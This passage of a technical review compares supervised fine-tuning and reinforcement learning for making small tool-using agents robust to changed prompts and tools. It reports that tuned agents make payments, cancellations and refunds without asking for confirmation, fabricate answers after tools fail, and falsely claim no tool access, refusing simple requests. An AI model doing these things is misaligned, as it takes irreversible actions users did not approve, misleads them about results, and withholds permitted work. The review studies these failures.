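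Agent-FLAN lost most of its lead when the commands for taking, heating, cooling and cleaning changed, but kept more than half of it under the other two changes. The verdict on the model as a whole therefore has to be "undecided", but there is good support for the narrower claim that it depended on the wording of particular commands.

The verdict on AgentRefine is also undecided, despite its having the highest retained gain. It never trained on ALFWorld's prompts, so its score could not drop from losing wording it had learned.

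## Whether imitation memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

Research suggests that training on one fixed set of instructions causes much of the prompt overfitting seen after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Earlier experiments, which used such a fixed set, popularised the explanation that SFT itself makes a model memorise its training text, while reinforcement learning (RL) teaches skills that carry over to new prompts.

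### The original experiments

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that reads text and images. The study used two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24. In V-IRL, it follows walking directions through real city streets.

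Each task used one rule in training and another in testing, and the prompt stated the current rule. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The walking agent learned to turn by compass direction, such as "north" or "southwest", and then had to use "left" or "slightly right" in the test.

Both methods used equal amounts of computation and continued from the same checkpoint, which had already had a first round of SFT. The table shows the share of card games solved and the share of correct steps in the walking task, both under the new rules.

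| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Walking, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Walking, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The text version of the walking task is the most informative because it comes close to just renaming the actions. Its directions contain phrases like "turn left to face east", which give the answer under either rule, so the agent mainly has to notice which words it may use. The shared starting model, which had already been through a first round of SFT, did this in 80.8% of steps, so only prolonged SFT destroyed the ability.

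The card results are weaker evidence. RL added only about 3 points, and the paper's example test prompt contradicts itself. Its task description gives the face cards their new values, but its output instructions still set them all to 10. If the tests used that prompt, the model produced some of the wrong formulas by following the output instructions.

RL's advantage also depended on repeated attempts, not just the reward. In the text version of the card game, the RL model could try several times and read a checker's feedback after each attempt, while the SFT model learned from single correct answers without feedback. The RL model's score under the new rule rose by 5.99 points with ten attempts, but by only 0.48 with one.

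Every RL run on the card game failed without the first round of SFT, because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the checker couldn't extract an answer. RL also failed when it started from a walking agent that had been given too much SFT and got fewer than 1% of its steps right under the new rule.

Chu and colleagues considered whether narrow data caused the memorisation. They ran SFT on records that included mistakes and the checker's messages, and the model still got worse under the new rule. They concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than from the data. But these records varied the attempts at a solution, not the rule, so the model could still fit them without using the rule.

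### Right moves in the wrong words

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation directly in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. (They are not the group behind the Hammer models.) They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the card game and on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. For Sokoban, a search program supplied 3,981 positions with the best move in each. Every position used a 6×6 grid with one box, and the prompt always called the moves up, down, left and right.

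In the tests, the prompt gave the moves new names, for example 1 for up and 2 for down. Qwen solved 98% of the puzzles with the trained names and none with the new ones.

Qwen might have scored zero because the new prompt disrupted its ability to find the right moves, or because it found them but wrote "up" where the prompt required "1". To test this, Lin and colleagues kept the new prompt but had the scorer accept only the old names. Qwen then solved 93% of the puzzles. Each puzzle takes a series of good moves, and a single bad push can make it unsolvable, so a model that had lost its skill could not have scored this well. Qwen's output depended on the grid but not on the sentence that named the moves. Llama showed the same pattern, scoring 92% with the trained names, zero with the new ones, and 90% when the scorer accepted the old names under the new prompt.

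This test resembles canonicalised scoring, but using the old names is still an error, because the prompt stated the new ones and a real game would reject the old ones.

The training objective explains why a model might learn to ignore that sentence. Let $s$ be a position, $a^*(s)$ the best move, and $m$ the rule that turns moves into words. With one fixed rule $m_0$, SFT maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log \pi_\theta(m_0(a^*(s)) \mid m_0, s)\right]$$

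A model that always writes "up" regardless of $m_0$ can do just as well on this objective as one that uses the rule. Qwen could follow the instruction early in training, when most of its replies used the names specified in the prompt, but the share that did so fell quickly as training continued.

Lin and colleagues' remedy was to draw four random words for each training example and use them as the names of the moves. Training then maximises

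$$\mathbb{E}_{s,m}\left[\log \pi_\theta(m(a^*(s)) \mid m, s)\right]$$

and a model can't predict the right word without reading $m$. The table shows the share of Sokoban puzzles that Qwen solved after each kind of training. The "old names" column is the test in which the prompt gives new names but the scorer accepts only the old ones.

| Training | Trained names | Letters | Numbers | Random symbols | Old names | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid, two boxes |
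|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| SFT on reasoning | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied names | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| RL | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

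Varied names almost eliminated the problem but lowered scores with the trained names by 7 points. On harder puzzles, they lowered scores slightly. For those puzzles, the models needed reasoning traces, which are training texts that work through the position before giving the move. Combining varied names with reasoning traces gave the best scores on every measure of success.

Ignoring instructions doesn't explain every failure. In the card game, Qwen trained on answers scored 0.61 with the trained values and about 0.24 when the face cards counted as 5 or 7. Its answers to the new prompt scored only 0.01 when graded with the old values, so it wasn't simply applying the old rule. Llama, by contrast, scored 0.71 with the trained values and zero with the new ones, but its answers to the new prompt scored 0.68 when graded with the old values.

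### Comparing SFT with RL on the same puzzles

Lin and colleagues used GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards $r_i$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. The original models rarely earned a reward, so both had ten steps of SFT on reasoning traces before RL.

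Qwen's RL runs used fixed names, so the closest comparison is with SFT on reasoning traces with fixed names. Averaged over the three sets of new names, RL scored 0.67 and this SFT scored 0.58. RL therefore depended somewhat less on the trained names, mostly because it did better with random symbols, but SFT did better on all three kinds of harder puzzle. RL's scores with new names, 0.55 to 0.76, were well below those of SFT with varied names.

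Llama's RL run in Sokoban went badly. It solved 43% of puzzles with the trained names, 10% to 28% with new names, and 2% to 18% of the harder puzzles. A model that fails on more than half of the ordinary puzzles hasn't learned the game properly, so its other scores are weak evidence about whether RL generalises. The run does show that RL can fail where SFT succeeds. Llama's RL run in the card game went well. It scored 0.92 with the trained values and over 0.80 when face cards counted as 5 or 7. With five cards instead of four it reached 0.37, well above the best SFT result for Llama (0.23).

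Several details of the set-up favour SFT. The best SFT models imitated reasoning traces from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by RL on the same tasks. In Sokoban, RL rewarded the model for matching the search program's move rather than for solving the puzzle, which makes it closer to imitation than RL usually is. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's checkpoint by its average test score, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high.

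One further experiment may explain why RL did better with a fixed prompt. Lin and colleagues added a penalty for moving the model's parameters $\theta$ away from their original values $\theta_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no varied names, Llama's Sokoban scores with new names rose from zero to between 0.48 and 0.67, but its score with the trained names fell from 0.92 to 0.77. Keeping the trained model close to the original evidently preserves some of the original's ability to follow instructions. Lin and colleagues cite earlier findings that RL changes a model less than SFT does, which could explain RL's advantage here.

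### Both methods in one tool-use sandbox

Card games and Sokoban don't involve tool calls, but Lv and colleagues' assistant for looking up places in Beijing does. They used it to compare the two methods, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 tasks with either 800 steps of SFT or 280 steps of GRPO and testing it on 880 others. Each task took one to six calls. The RL reward was 0.8 for a correct answer plus 0.2 for correct formatting. To keep the model from answering from memory, they replaced all place names and telephone numbers with invented ones.

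They grouped their tests into four levels: perceiving requests and tools, interacting with feedback, reasoning about rules and plans, and "internalisation", which covers new domains and impossible tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the retained gain over the untuned model in brackets. An asterisk marks an average over tests that each changed a single tool.

| Change | Untuned | SFT | RL |
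|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Key "args" becomes "arguments" | 31.8 | 81.6 (94%) | 92.4 (98%) |
| Request in unusual phrasing | 20.9 | 78.3 (108%) | 74.8 (87%) |
| Request padded with irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 (116%) | 61.0 (76%) |
| Tool gets a random name* | 22.4 | 65.2 (81%) | 86.0 (103%) |
| Description forbids a tool's old use* | 20.8 | 49.8 (55%) | 68.7 (77%) |
| Tool returns nothing* | 19.8 | 55.2 (67%) | 62.5 (69%) |
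| Tool names its replacement* | 23.1 | 57.3 (65%) | 89.1 (106%) |
| Price formula changes* | 29.2 | 72.7 (82%) | 92.4 (102%) |
| Order of tools reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 (37%) | 43.6 (38%) |
| Medical domain | 26.8 | 59.2 (61%) | 87.8 (98%) |

Neither method tied the model to the exact key names in its call format. The RL model coped much better with changes to the tools, but the SFT model coped better with changes to the user's request, so on these tests the claim that imitation memorises and reinforcement learning generalises is wrong, or at least incomplete. When irrelevant text surrounded the request, the SFT model led by 14 points, far more than chance would explain with 880 tasks. Its 3.5-point lead on unusual phrasing could be due to chance.

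The hardest change to a single tool affected the adult ticket price calculator. Its new description restricted it to service fees, and a tool with a different name now calculated the prices. The SFT model's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 40.8%, a relative loss of 50.4%. The untuned model's accuracy fell from 29.3% to 20.6%, a relative loss of 29.8%, and the RL model's fell from 91.4% to 64.3%, a relative loss of 29.6%. Some of the difficulty therefore does not come from tuning, and RL barely changed the relative loss compared with the untuned model.

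SFT did create a new habit of calling the forbidden ticket tool, though. The untuned model called it at a rate of 1.6%, the RL model at 4.8% and the SFT model at 23.4%. All the single-tool tests probably understate such effects, because many of the 880 tasks didn't need the tool in question. For example, only about a third concerned prices.

Lv and colleagues write that robustness declines as training continues. For the ticket tool, this is true of the RL model, which kept 82% of its accuracy after 40 steps and 70% after 280. But the SFT model became more robust, keeping 32% after 200 steps and 50% after 800, so stopping SFT early wouldn't have helped here, though it might have in Sokoban.

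RL's advantage over SFT was largest when a tool returned a message saying that it was unavailable and naming a replacement. In a similar test, the distance tool returned a message saying that it now required "mode=3". The RL model repeated the call with the new mode, whereas the SFT model misinterpreted the message and looked up a telephone number. The SFT records contained only successful calls, so the model had never been trained on a result that required a change of plan. It apparently learned to disregard feedback, much as the Sokoban model learned to disregard the names of the moves. RL training included the model's own failed calls and their error codes. When a tool returned nothing, and so gave no hint about what to do, the two models kept about the same share of their gains.

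Both models did badly when the tools had to run in a new order. In training, a place's name led to its coordinates, which led to its telephone number. In the test, the name led directly to the telephone number. Both models often still followed the old order, and they retained less than two-fifths of their gains. The SFT result is unstable, since the three earlier checkpoints scored only 13% to 17%.

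On impossible tasks, such as when a necessary tool failed and had no substitute, the right response was to decline. The untuned model did so in 12.2% of cases and the SFT model in 0.2%. The RL model also rarely declined. The SFT model typically answered as though the tool had worked, while the RL model often acknowledged the failure and then made up an answer. In one case, the RL model noted that the distance tool was unavailable and answered 10,000 metres anyway. Every training task had a solution, so neither method had taught the model to decline.

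The simulated tools don't seem to have caused these patterns. When Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both models, the main differences between SFT and RL reappeared.

### Adding disturbances to the SFT records

If clean records teach a model to ignore tool descriptions and feedback, then adding disturbances to the records should help. Lv and colleagues replaced a share $\alpha$ of the clean data $D$ with altered copies $G(D)$:

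$$D_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,D \,\cup\, \alpha\, G(D)$$

The main results use $\alpha = 0.3$, with records altered in three ways. Some gained an unexpected tool result followed by a suitable correction, others ended in an unrecoverable error and a refusal, and the rest had reworded tool names and descriptions.

The table shows how much of its accuracy the model lost after 800 steps of SFT, and how often it correctly refused impossible tasks.

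| Altered records | Forbidden tool | Tool names its replacement | Third test | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| All three kinds | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |
| Unexpected results only | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Refusals only | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |

Training on each kind of record mostly fixed the failures that resembled it. For example, training on recovery from bad results taught the model almost nothing about when to refuse. We would expect this if SFT teaches a model to attend to whatever varies in its data and ignore the rest.

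The most impressive result is on the forbidden-tool test, where imitation had looked worst. The SFT model trained on altered records lost 4.1% of its accuracy, while the RL model lost 29.6%. This shows that changing the data can matter more than changing the method. It doesn't show that SFT is the better method, because the RL model wasn't trained on the altered records.

The other columns need more caution. Some of the unexpected results in the altered records came from tools that named a replacement, so the model had practised that situation. The ordinary SFT model's loss on that test is also 21% to 41% in the detailed results, depending on the tool, rather than 45.3%. Lv and colleagues describe the third test as the reversed tool order, but the figures for the untuned and ordinary SFT models match their detailed results for the medical domain. It is therefore unclear whether altered records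 help with a new order of tools, the change that hurt both methods most. The results don't show how often the retrained model refused tasks it could have solved, although its small losses elsewhere suggest this was uncommon.

### When SFT generalises in mathematics

Several studies from 2026 cast doubt on the slogan that SFT memorises and RL generalises, using mathematics tasks rather than tool use. They can't show whether an agent will read a new tool definition, but they are relevant to the claim that SFT inherently memorises.

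Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse than RL, but it also used far less text, because RL training used eight generated answers per problem. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT the same number of answers, about 138,000, it generalised about as well as RL. SFT on a mixture of 90% answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B did better than RL.

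As in Lin and colleagues' study, the most successful SFT depended on a model already trained with RL. The result shows that imitation can teach a general skill, but not that a developer could get the same model without RL.

Some of the differences in this study may also come from answer formats. MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve tests, offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%. The original model scored 9.2, the RL model 45.7, and a model trained by SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers only 1.1. The 1.1 is so far below chance that the scorer probably couldn't parse most of that model's answers. MMLU-Pro alone accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that RL added to the average.

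Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that the length of training matters too. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces. After one pass through the data, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, was lower than before training. After eight passes it had risen from 64.2% to 68.9%. When they instead trained the model on the same problems with short human solutions of mixed quality, its score fell to 52.8%. Imitation could therefore strengthen or weaken instruction-following, depending on what the model imitated. However, the model had not been instruction-tuned, so it had less of this ability to lose than the chat models agent developers usually start from.

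Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same problems and with the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks, but results on more general tests were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better overall, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward. Their SFT data also came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, whereas GRPO trained the 14B model on its own attempts.

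*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning in models that read images, but treats the gap as a data problem and proposes to narrow it by filtering the training examples.

### SFT before RL, and RL on a fixed prompt

Developers often use SFT before RL, so the choice is partly how much SFT to do. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites findings that SFT before RL helps mainly when the original model is weak and can do harm when it is strong. It also cites evidence that early SFT checkpoints make better starting points for RL, and that a checkpoint's score is an unreliable guide to which one to use. Similarly, Chu and colleagues found that RL failed both without any SFT and after too much of it. For a small agent, it seems sensible to use just enough SFT for the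 model to produce readable calls and earn some rewards, and to test that checkpoint with reworded instructions before starting RL.

RL still needs varied prompts. If the instructions never change, a model can get full reward without using them, just as it can reach a low SFT loss without using them. The RL-tuned household agents fit this pattern. GiGPO-7B usually failed when goals used synonyms for objects, and Aissi and colleagues' models did worse under new layouts unless their training had varied the layout.

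## Choosing training data so that the skill survives a new interface

Varied training examples can make a small model's skills less dependent on one interface. But the model may also pick up unintended habits, and tests that resemble the training tasks can miss them. Both happened when Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models as office assistants.

### Teaching a model what its calls do

Kovalenko and Redchych observed that small models delete things without asking, repeat actions and look up data they already have. In their simulated office, EffectWorld, every tool has a label for the effect of a call:

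| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it for a value you already know |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move a meeting | Read the data first |
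| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email | Ask the user to confirm |

The tool declarations also specify whether a call is harmless to repeat and which data it reads or changes. A program can therefore replay an agent's calls on a fresh copy of the office and check for broken rules, without a human or AI judge. To succeed, the agent must reach the goal, report the required facts, change nothing else and break no safety rule. The model doesn't see these labels by default, but its prompt states the main rules.

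A program generated 2,988 training tasks of nine kinds, such as cancelling a meeting or replying to an email, along with the best sequence of calls for each. Kovalenko and Redchych recorded every solution twice, once with one call per turn and once with several linked calls in a turn where possible. They mixed these 5,976 records with about 15,000 from three public collections of tool-use data.

They trained the models with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction, called an adapter:

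$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so the correction has far fewer parameters than $W$. For Qwen3-4B, the main model in the study, the adapter had 26 million parameters, less than 1% of the model's total. Two passes over the data took about ten hours on a single A100 GPU.

The table shows results in per cent for the full training data and a filtered version. The EffectWorld scores are for the mode that allows several calls per turn.

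| Test | Untuned Qwen3-4B | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffectWorld: familiar kinds of task | 52.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| EffectWorld: familiar and new kinds, with distractor tools | 51.7 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| EffectWorld: online shop | 74.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BFCL: calls for prompts by the benchmark's authors | 88.0 | 31.4 | 84.8 |
| BFCL: calls for prompts by users | 76.2 | 58.2 | 76.5 |
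| BFCL: conversations of several turns | 21.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| BFCL: declining when no tool fits | 88.8 | 95.8 | 75.0 |

The gain in the second row comes almost entirely from familiar kinds of task. Kovalenko and Redchych describe this test as one with unseen kinds of task, but it mixes eight new kinds with the nine from training. With the filtered data, average success rose from 46.3% to 99.3% on the familiar kinds, but only from 57.3% to 59.7% on the new ones. The model learned to do familiar tasks despite six irrelevant tools in its prompt.

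Tuning made the model worse at some of the new tasks. When the user asked for a reply to someone who had never written, success fell from 74.5% to 19.1%, because the tuned model often acted on the request anyway. When two contacts had the same first name, neither the untuned nor the tuned model ever asked which one the user meant.

The shop is a better test of transfer because none of its 17 tools shares a name or a parameter with the office tools. Tuning raised success there by 8.2 points (95% interval 3.3 to 13.2), and the tuned model wrote about a third as much text per task. But it also made 24 payments, cancellations or refunds without confirmation in 547 tasks, compared with 7 for the untuned model. Success at buying an item fell from 75% to between 21% and 39%, depending on the version of the training data.

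The model had learned to ask before using the office's destructive tools, but this habit carried over poorly to other destructive tools. Kovalenko and Redchych tried to fix this by stating the tools' effects in their descriptions and renaming the office tools in a third of the office records. Unconfirmed actions fell only from 24 to 19, and the reduction in safety violations wasn't statistically significant.

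### How public data taught a model to refuse

The model trained on the full data did almost perfectly on familiar office tasks but nearly stopped calling tools on parts of BFCL. It answered 374 of 400 simple requests for Python functions without a call, while the untuned model made a call every time. In 255 of those answers, it wrote that it didn't have access to the tool, although the tool was in its prompt.

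Kovalenko and Redchych traced the problem to the public data. About 780 records from one collection contained stock refusals, such as claims that the assistant had no access to a suitable tool. About 16% of all training examples also began without a tool call. The model apparently learned to answer any request involving a calculation with these refusals.

Filtering the data brought the first BFCL score back up from 31.4 to 84.8. The filter removed 1,751 public records with refusal templates, limited how many records from each public source could begin without a tool call, and dropped an arithmetic question that the office data answered without a tool. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell how much of the recovery came from removing the refusals, but the wording of the model's answers suggests that the refusals were an important cause of the low score.

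Testing only on familiar tasks would have missed the failure, since the model scored 99.4% on them after training on the full data and 99.2% after training on the filtered data. The other EffectWorld tests would have missed it too, because the model beat its untuned version on both. Every EffectWorld task either needs a call or clearly doesn't, so the tests never included the kind of request that triggered refusals. Some BFCL scores improved, because a model that refuses nearly everything does well when the right answer is to decline. A developer should therefore also count replies without a call on an outside benchmark, separately for prompts that need a call and prompts that don't.

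Tuning on the filtered data made the model less likely to decline requests that no available tool could serve. It declined 75.0% of such requests in BFCL, down from 88.8% before tuning. For example, when a user asked for an external rate of return, it called a tool for the internal rate of return. Every public record left in the filtered data contained a call, so the model was never trained on a request for which the available tools looked suitable but weren't.

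Kovalenko and Redchych tried two kinds of example to restore this ability. Removing the necessary tool from a tenth of the office tasks left the score at 75.0%. Replacing 1,500 public records with near misses, where the available tools were on the right topic but couldn't do the job, raised it to 89.6%. The near misses also gave the model the best overall BFCL average, 70.0 against 68.7 before tuning. But in the shop, unconfirmed destructive actions rose from 24 to 64, and success fell back to 73.9%. Anyone adding near misses should also include examples of asking for confirmation, and test whether the model still asks when the tools are new.

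There is a similar trade-off at 7B. Hammer-7B, from Lin and colleagues, was trained with extra examples in which no function was suitable, yet it declined unsuitable BFCL requests less often than xLAM-7B-fc (72.9% against 79.8%). It was better at recognising when a function was relevant (92.7% against 80.5%). The two were built on different base models, so the extra examples may not explain these differences.

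Training against bad actions was no substitute for good examples. In one method that Kovalenko and Redchych tried, unlikelihood training, the loss falls as the model gives less probability $p_\theta$ to the tokens $y_t$ in the bad part $S$ of a response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \log\left(1 - p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far. This method and two related ones lowered success in the shop by 12 to 21 points compared with the same number of extra steps of ordinary SFT. With unlikelihood training, success at adding several items to the cart fell from 96% to 30%, probably because it penalised doing similar actions one at a time.

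### Results for other small models

The same filtered data greatly improved three other models in EffectWorld. The table shows scores before and after training, in per cent.

| Model | Familiar tasks | Familiar and new tasks | Online shop | BFCL average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.3 → 99.0 | 20.4 → 75.1 | 12.6 → 53.6 | 63.4 → 48.6 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 11.2 → 68.9 | 20.0 → 52.0 | 13.9 → 39.7 | 25.0 → 54.9 |
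| Falcon3-3B | 3.8 → 99.0 | 12.7 → 64.8 | 8.2 → 35.4 | 35.9 → 46.8 |

Qwen3-1.7B became worse on BFCL mainly because it declined fewer unsuitable requests, 35.4% after training compared with 81.2% before. Part of Phi-4-mini's gain came from format. BFCL couldn't parse any of Phi-4-mini's calls before training, so the model scored zero on the prompts written by the benchmark's authors. The same answers scored 24.7 when parsed more leniently, and training raised the official score to 74.5, so format accounts for about a third of the gain.

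All three models also made more unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds in the shop after training. The pattern is not specific to Qwen3-4B, but the study includes no model above 4B and only one training run for each main result. A developer working with a 7B model can use these results to decide which failures to test for, but not to predict the scores.

### Varying the prompt format

One possible remedy is to vary the prompt's layout during training so that the model learns to ignore it. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared this with other remedies on 52 tasks, using eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They changed details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after "Question", and measured sensitivity as the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across ten formats.

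LoRA training on varied formats gave the highest accuracy. But it reduced sensitivity to prompt format for only one of the eight models, compared with giving the untuned model two solved examples in its prompt. It made no significant difference for six models and increased sensitivity for one. Adding a loss that penalised different answers to different formats worsened both accuracy and sensitivity compared with LoRA training on varied formats alone.

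The researchers then tested the model on formats that combined familiar elements in new ways, and accuracy and sensitivity hardly changed. This isn't strong evidence of robustness, because the training had done little to reduce sensitivity. When the training examples came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of the untuned model given solved examples.

The most effective remedy without such shifts was batch calibration, which requires no training. It corrects for answers that a model favours under a particular format by subtracting each answer's average log-probability over a batch of $B$ inputs:

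$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[\log p(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log p(y \mid x_i)\right]$$

Batch calibration reduced sensitivity for six of the eight models, but it assumes the possible answers are about equally common. When one answer was right 90% of the time, its performance fell more than that of the other methods.

All 52 tasks are classification or multiple-choice questions, not agent tasks. Batch calibration needs a fixed set of answers, which an agent writing its own tool calls doesn't have. Agents may also be more sensitive to format than these results suggest. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy varied more than three times as much across formats when it wrote its answer freely as when a program picked the most probable option.

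Seleznyov and colleagues also didn't fine-tune a model on a single format, so their results don't show whether varying the formats kept tuning from making sensitivity worse. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) made that comparison in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, again on tasks that don't involve agents. They trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, scoring the overlap between a model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. Training on several templates instead of one raised Llama 3.2 1B's score under its worst template from 0.210 to 0.363. The benefit was less reliable at 8B. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 0.634 to 0.673 with the best methods, but several methods significantly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score under its worst template.

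The most reliable way to group templates was to use one per batch. Putting every version of an example in the same batch worked less well, apparently because the templates pulled 57% to 64% of the parameters in conflicting directions. Even after the best training, the gap between the best and worst template was at least 40% of performance.

These results are much weaker than those of Lin and colleagues in Sokoban, where the varied instructions determined the correct output. Changes in punctuation don't affect the correct answer, so training on them does less to teach a model to use its instructions. For an agent, varying the action names, tool descriptions and rules is probably more useful than varying the layout alone.

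### How much disturbance to add

Training data can also include tool failures and confusing requests, but adding more of them doesn't always help. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered 20%, 30% or 40% of their supervised records. They got the best results with 30%, although the differences were mostly small.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested NoisyAgent, a reinforcement learning method that gives the model 64 attempts at each task and disturbs at most half of them with unclear requests, failed tools, or incomplete or misleading results. The method increases the disturbance once the model does nearly as well on disturbed attempts as on undisturbed ones.

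On τ²-bench, ordinary RL raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 12.7 points without disturbances and 10.2 with them, so it retained 80% of its gain. NoisyAgent raised the score by 14.5 and 14.9 points, retaining 103%. But a model trained with disturbances in every attempt did worse on food-delivery tasks without disturbances, scoring 14.8, against 21.3 after ordinary RL and 22.3 with NoisyAgent. NoisyAgent also made the model's replies about twice as long, which would make it more expensive to run.

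### Which remedy for which failure

The table rates the evidence for agents with at least 7 billion parameters. PA-Tool renames tools using the model's own suggestions.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost | Evidence at 7B or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data | Loss of general ability during agent tuning | Ordinary conversations take up most of the training | Strong at 7B and 13B for preventing a collapse on held-out tasks; untested on reworded prompts |
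| Corrected mistakes | Failure to recover from errors | A strong model must produce and correct the attempts | Mixed at 8B: AgentRefine beat Agent-FLAN on new tasks, but mostly not the untuned Instruct model |
| Masked names | Reliance on familiar tool and parameter names | Little extra computation, but slower learning; descriptions must be complete | Moderate: Hammer's full recipe worked at 7B, but Lin and colleagues varied masking separately only at 1.5B |
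| Varied instructions | Ignoring the names or rules in the prompt | Several versions of the training prompts; sometimes a lower score on the original | Strong in simple games at 7B; mixed at 8B in the language tasks of Sadrieh and Štefánik |
| Perturbed feedback | Ignoring errors and unexpected results | Altered records or simulated failures; longer replies with NoisyAgent | Fairly strong: Lv and colleagues found gains with SFT at 7B, and NoisyAgent with RL at 8B and 32B, all with simulated tools |
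| Contrastive loss | Dependence on the prompt's layout | Several versions of each situation and an extra loss to tune | Weak: Aissi and colleagues tested it on agents only up to 1.3B; a related loss helped one of two 8B models on language tasks |
| Renamed tools (PA-Tool) | Tool names that don't suit the model | No training, but 32 suggestions per name and a list of the originals | Good at 7B and 8B for choosing tools; small gains on complete tasks |

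## Whether the problem belongs to small models

Large models also react to harmless changes in their prompts, so fragility isn't limited to small ones. Stronger models tend to lose less performance, though with many exceptions, and there is little evidence on whether a 13B agent is less fragile than a 7B one.

### Equivalent formats in Llama 2

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, changing only punctuation, spacing, capitalization and option numbering in the prompts. It also tested Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5.

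Sclar and colleagues treat a prompt format as a series of fields. In "Passage: [text] || Answer: [text]", each field has a label, a separator and a slot for text, and the bars join the fields. A grammar lists common alternatives for these elements. The researchers kept the words of the labels and the solved examples fixed, ruled out unnatural combinations, and drew ten formats at random for each task. Like Seleznyov and colleagues, they measured sensitivity as the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across the formats.

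The largest spread in accuracy between prompt formats was 76 points for the 13B model. The median across models and numbers of solved examples was only 7.5 points, but a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting. In a task that involved sorting passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would get 25%.

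To limit the computation needed to search 320 formats, the researchers used Thompson sampling. This method keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy, draws a value from each, and tests the format with the highest draw on another small batch of questions. Half the evaluations go toward finding the best format and half toward finding the worst. In this search, Llama 2 70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. That doesn't show that it is more sensitive than the smaller models, because a search through 320 formats will find more extreme scores than a sample of ten. GPT-3.5's median over 320 formats was 6.4 points, although the scoring method differed.

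Which model size scored higher also depended on the prompt format. When either the 13B or the 70B model led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. Comparing two sizes under a single prompt therefore risks ranking them wrongly.

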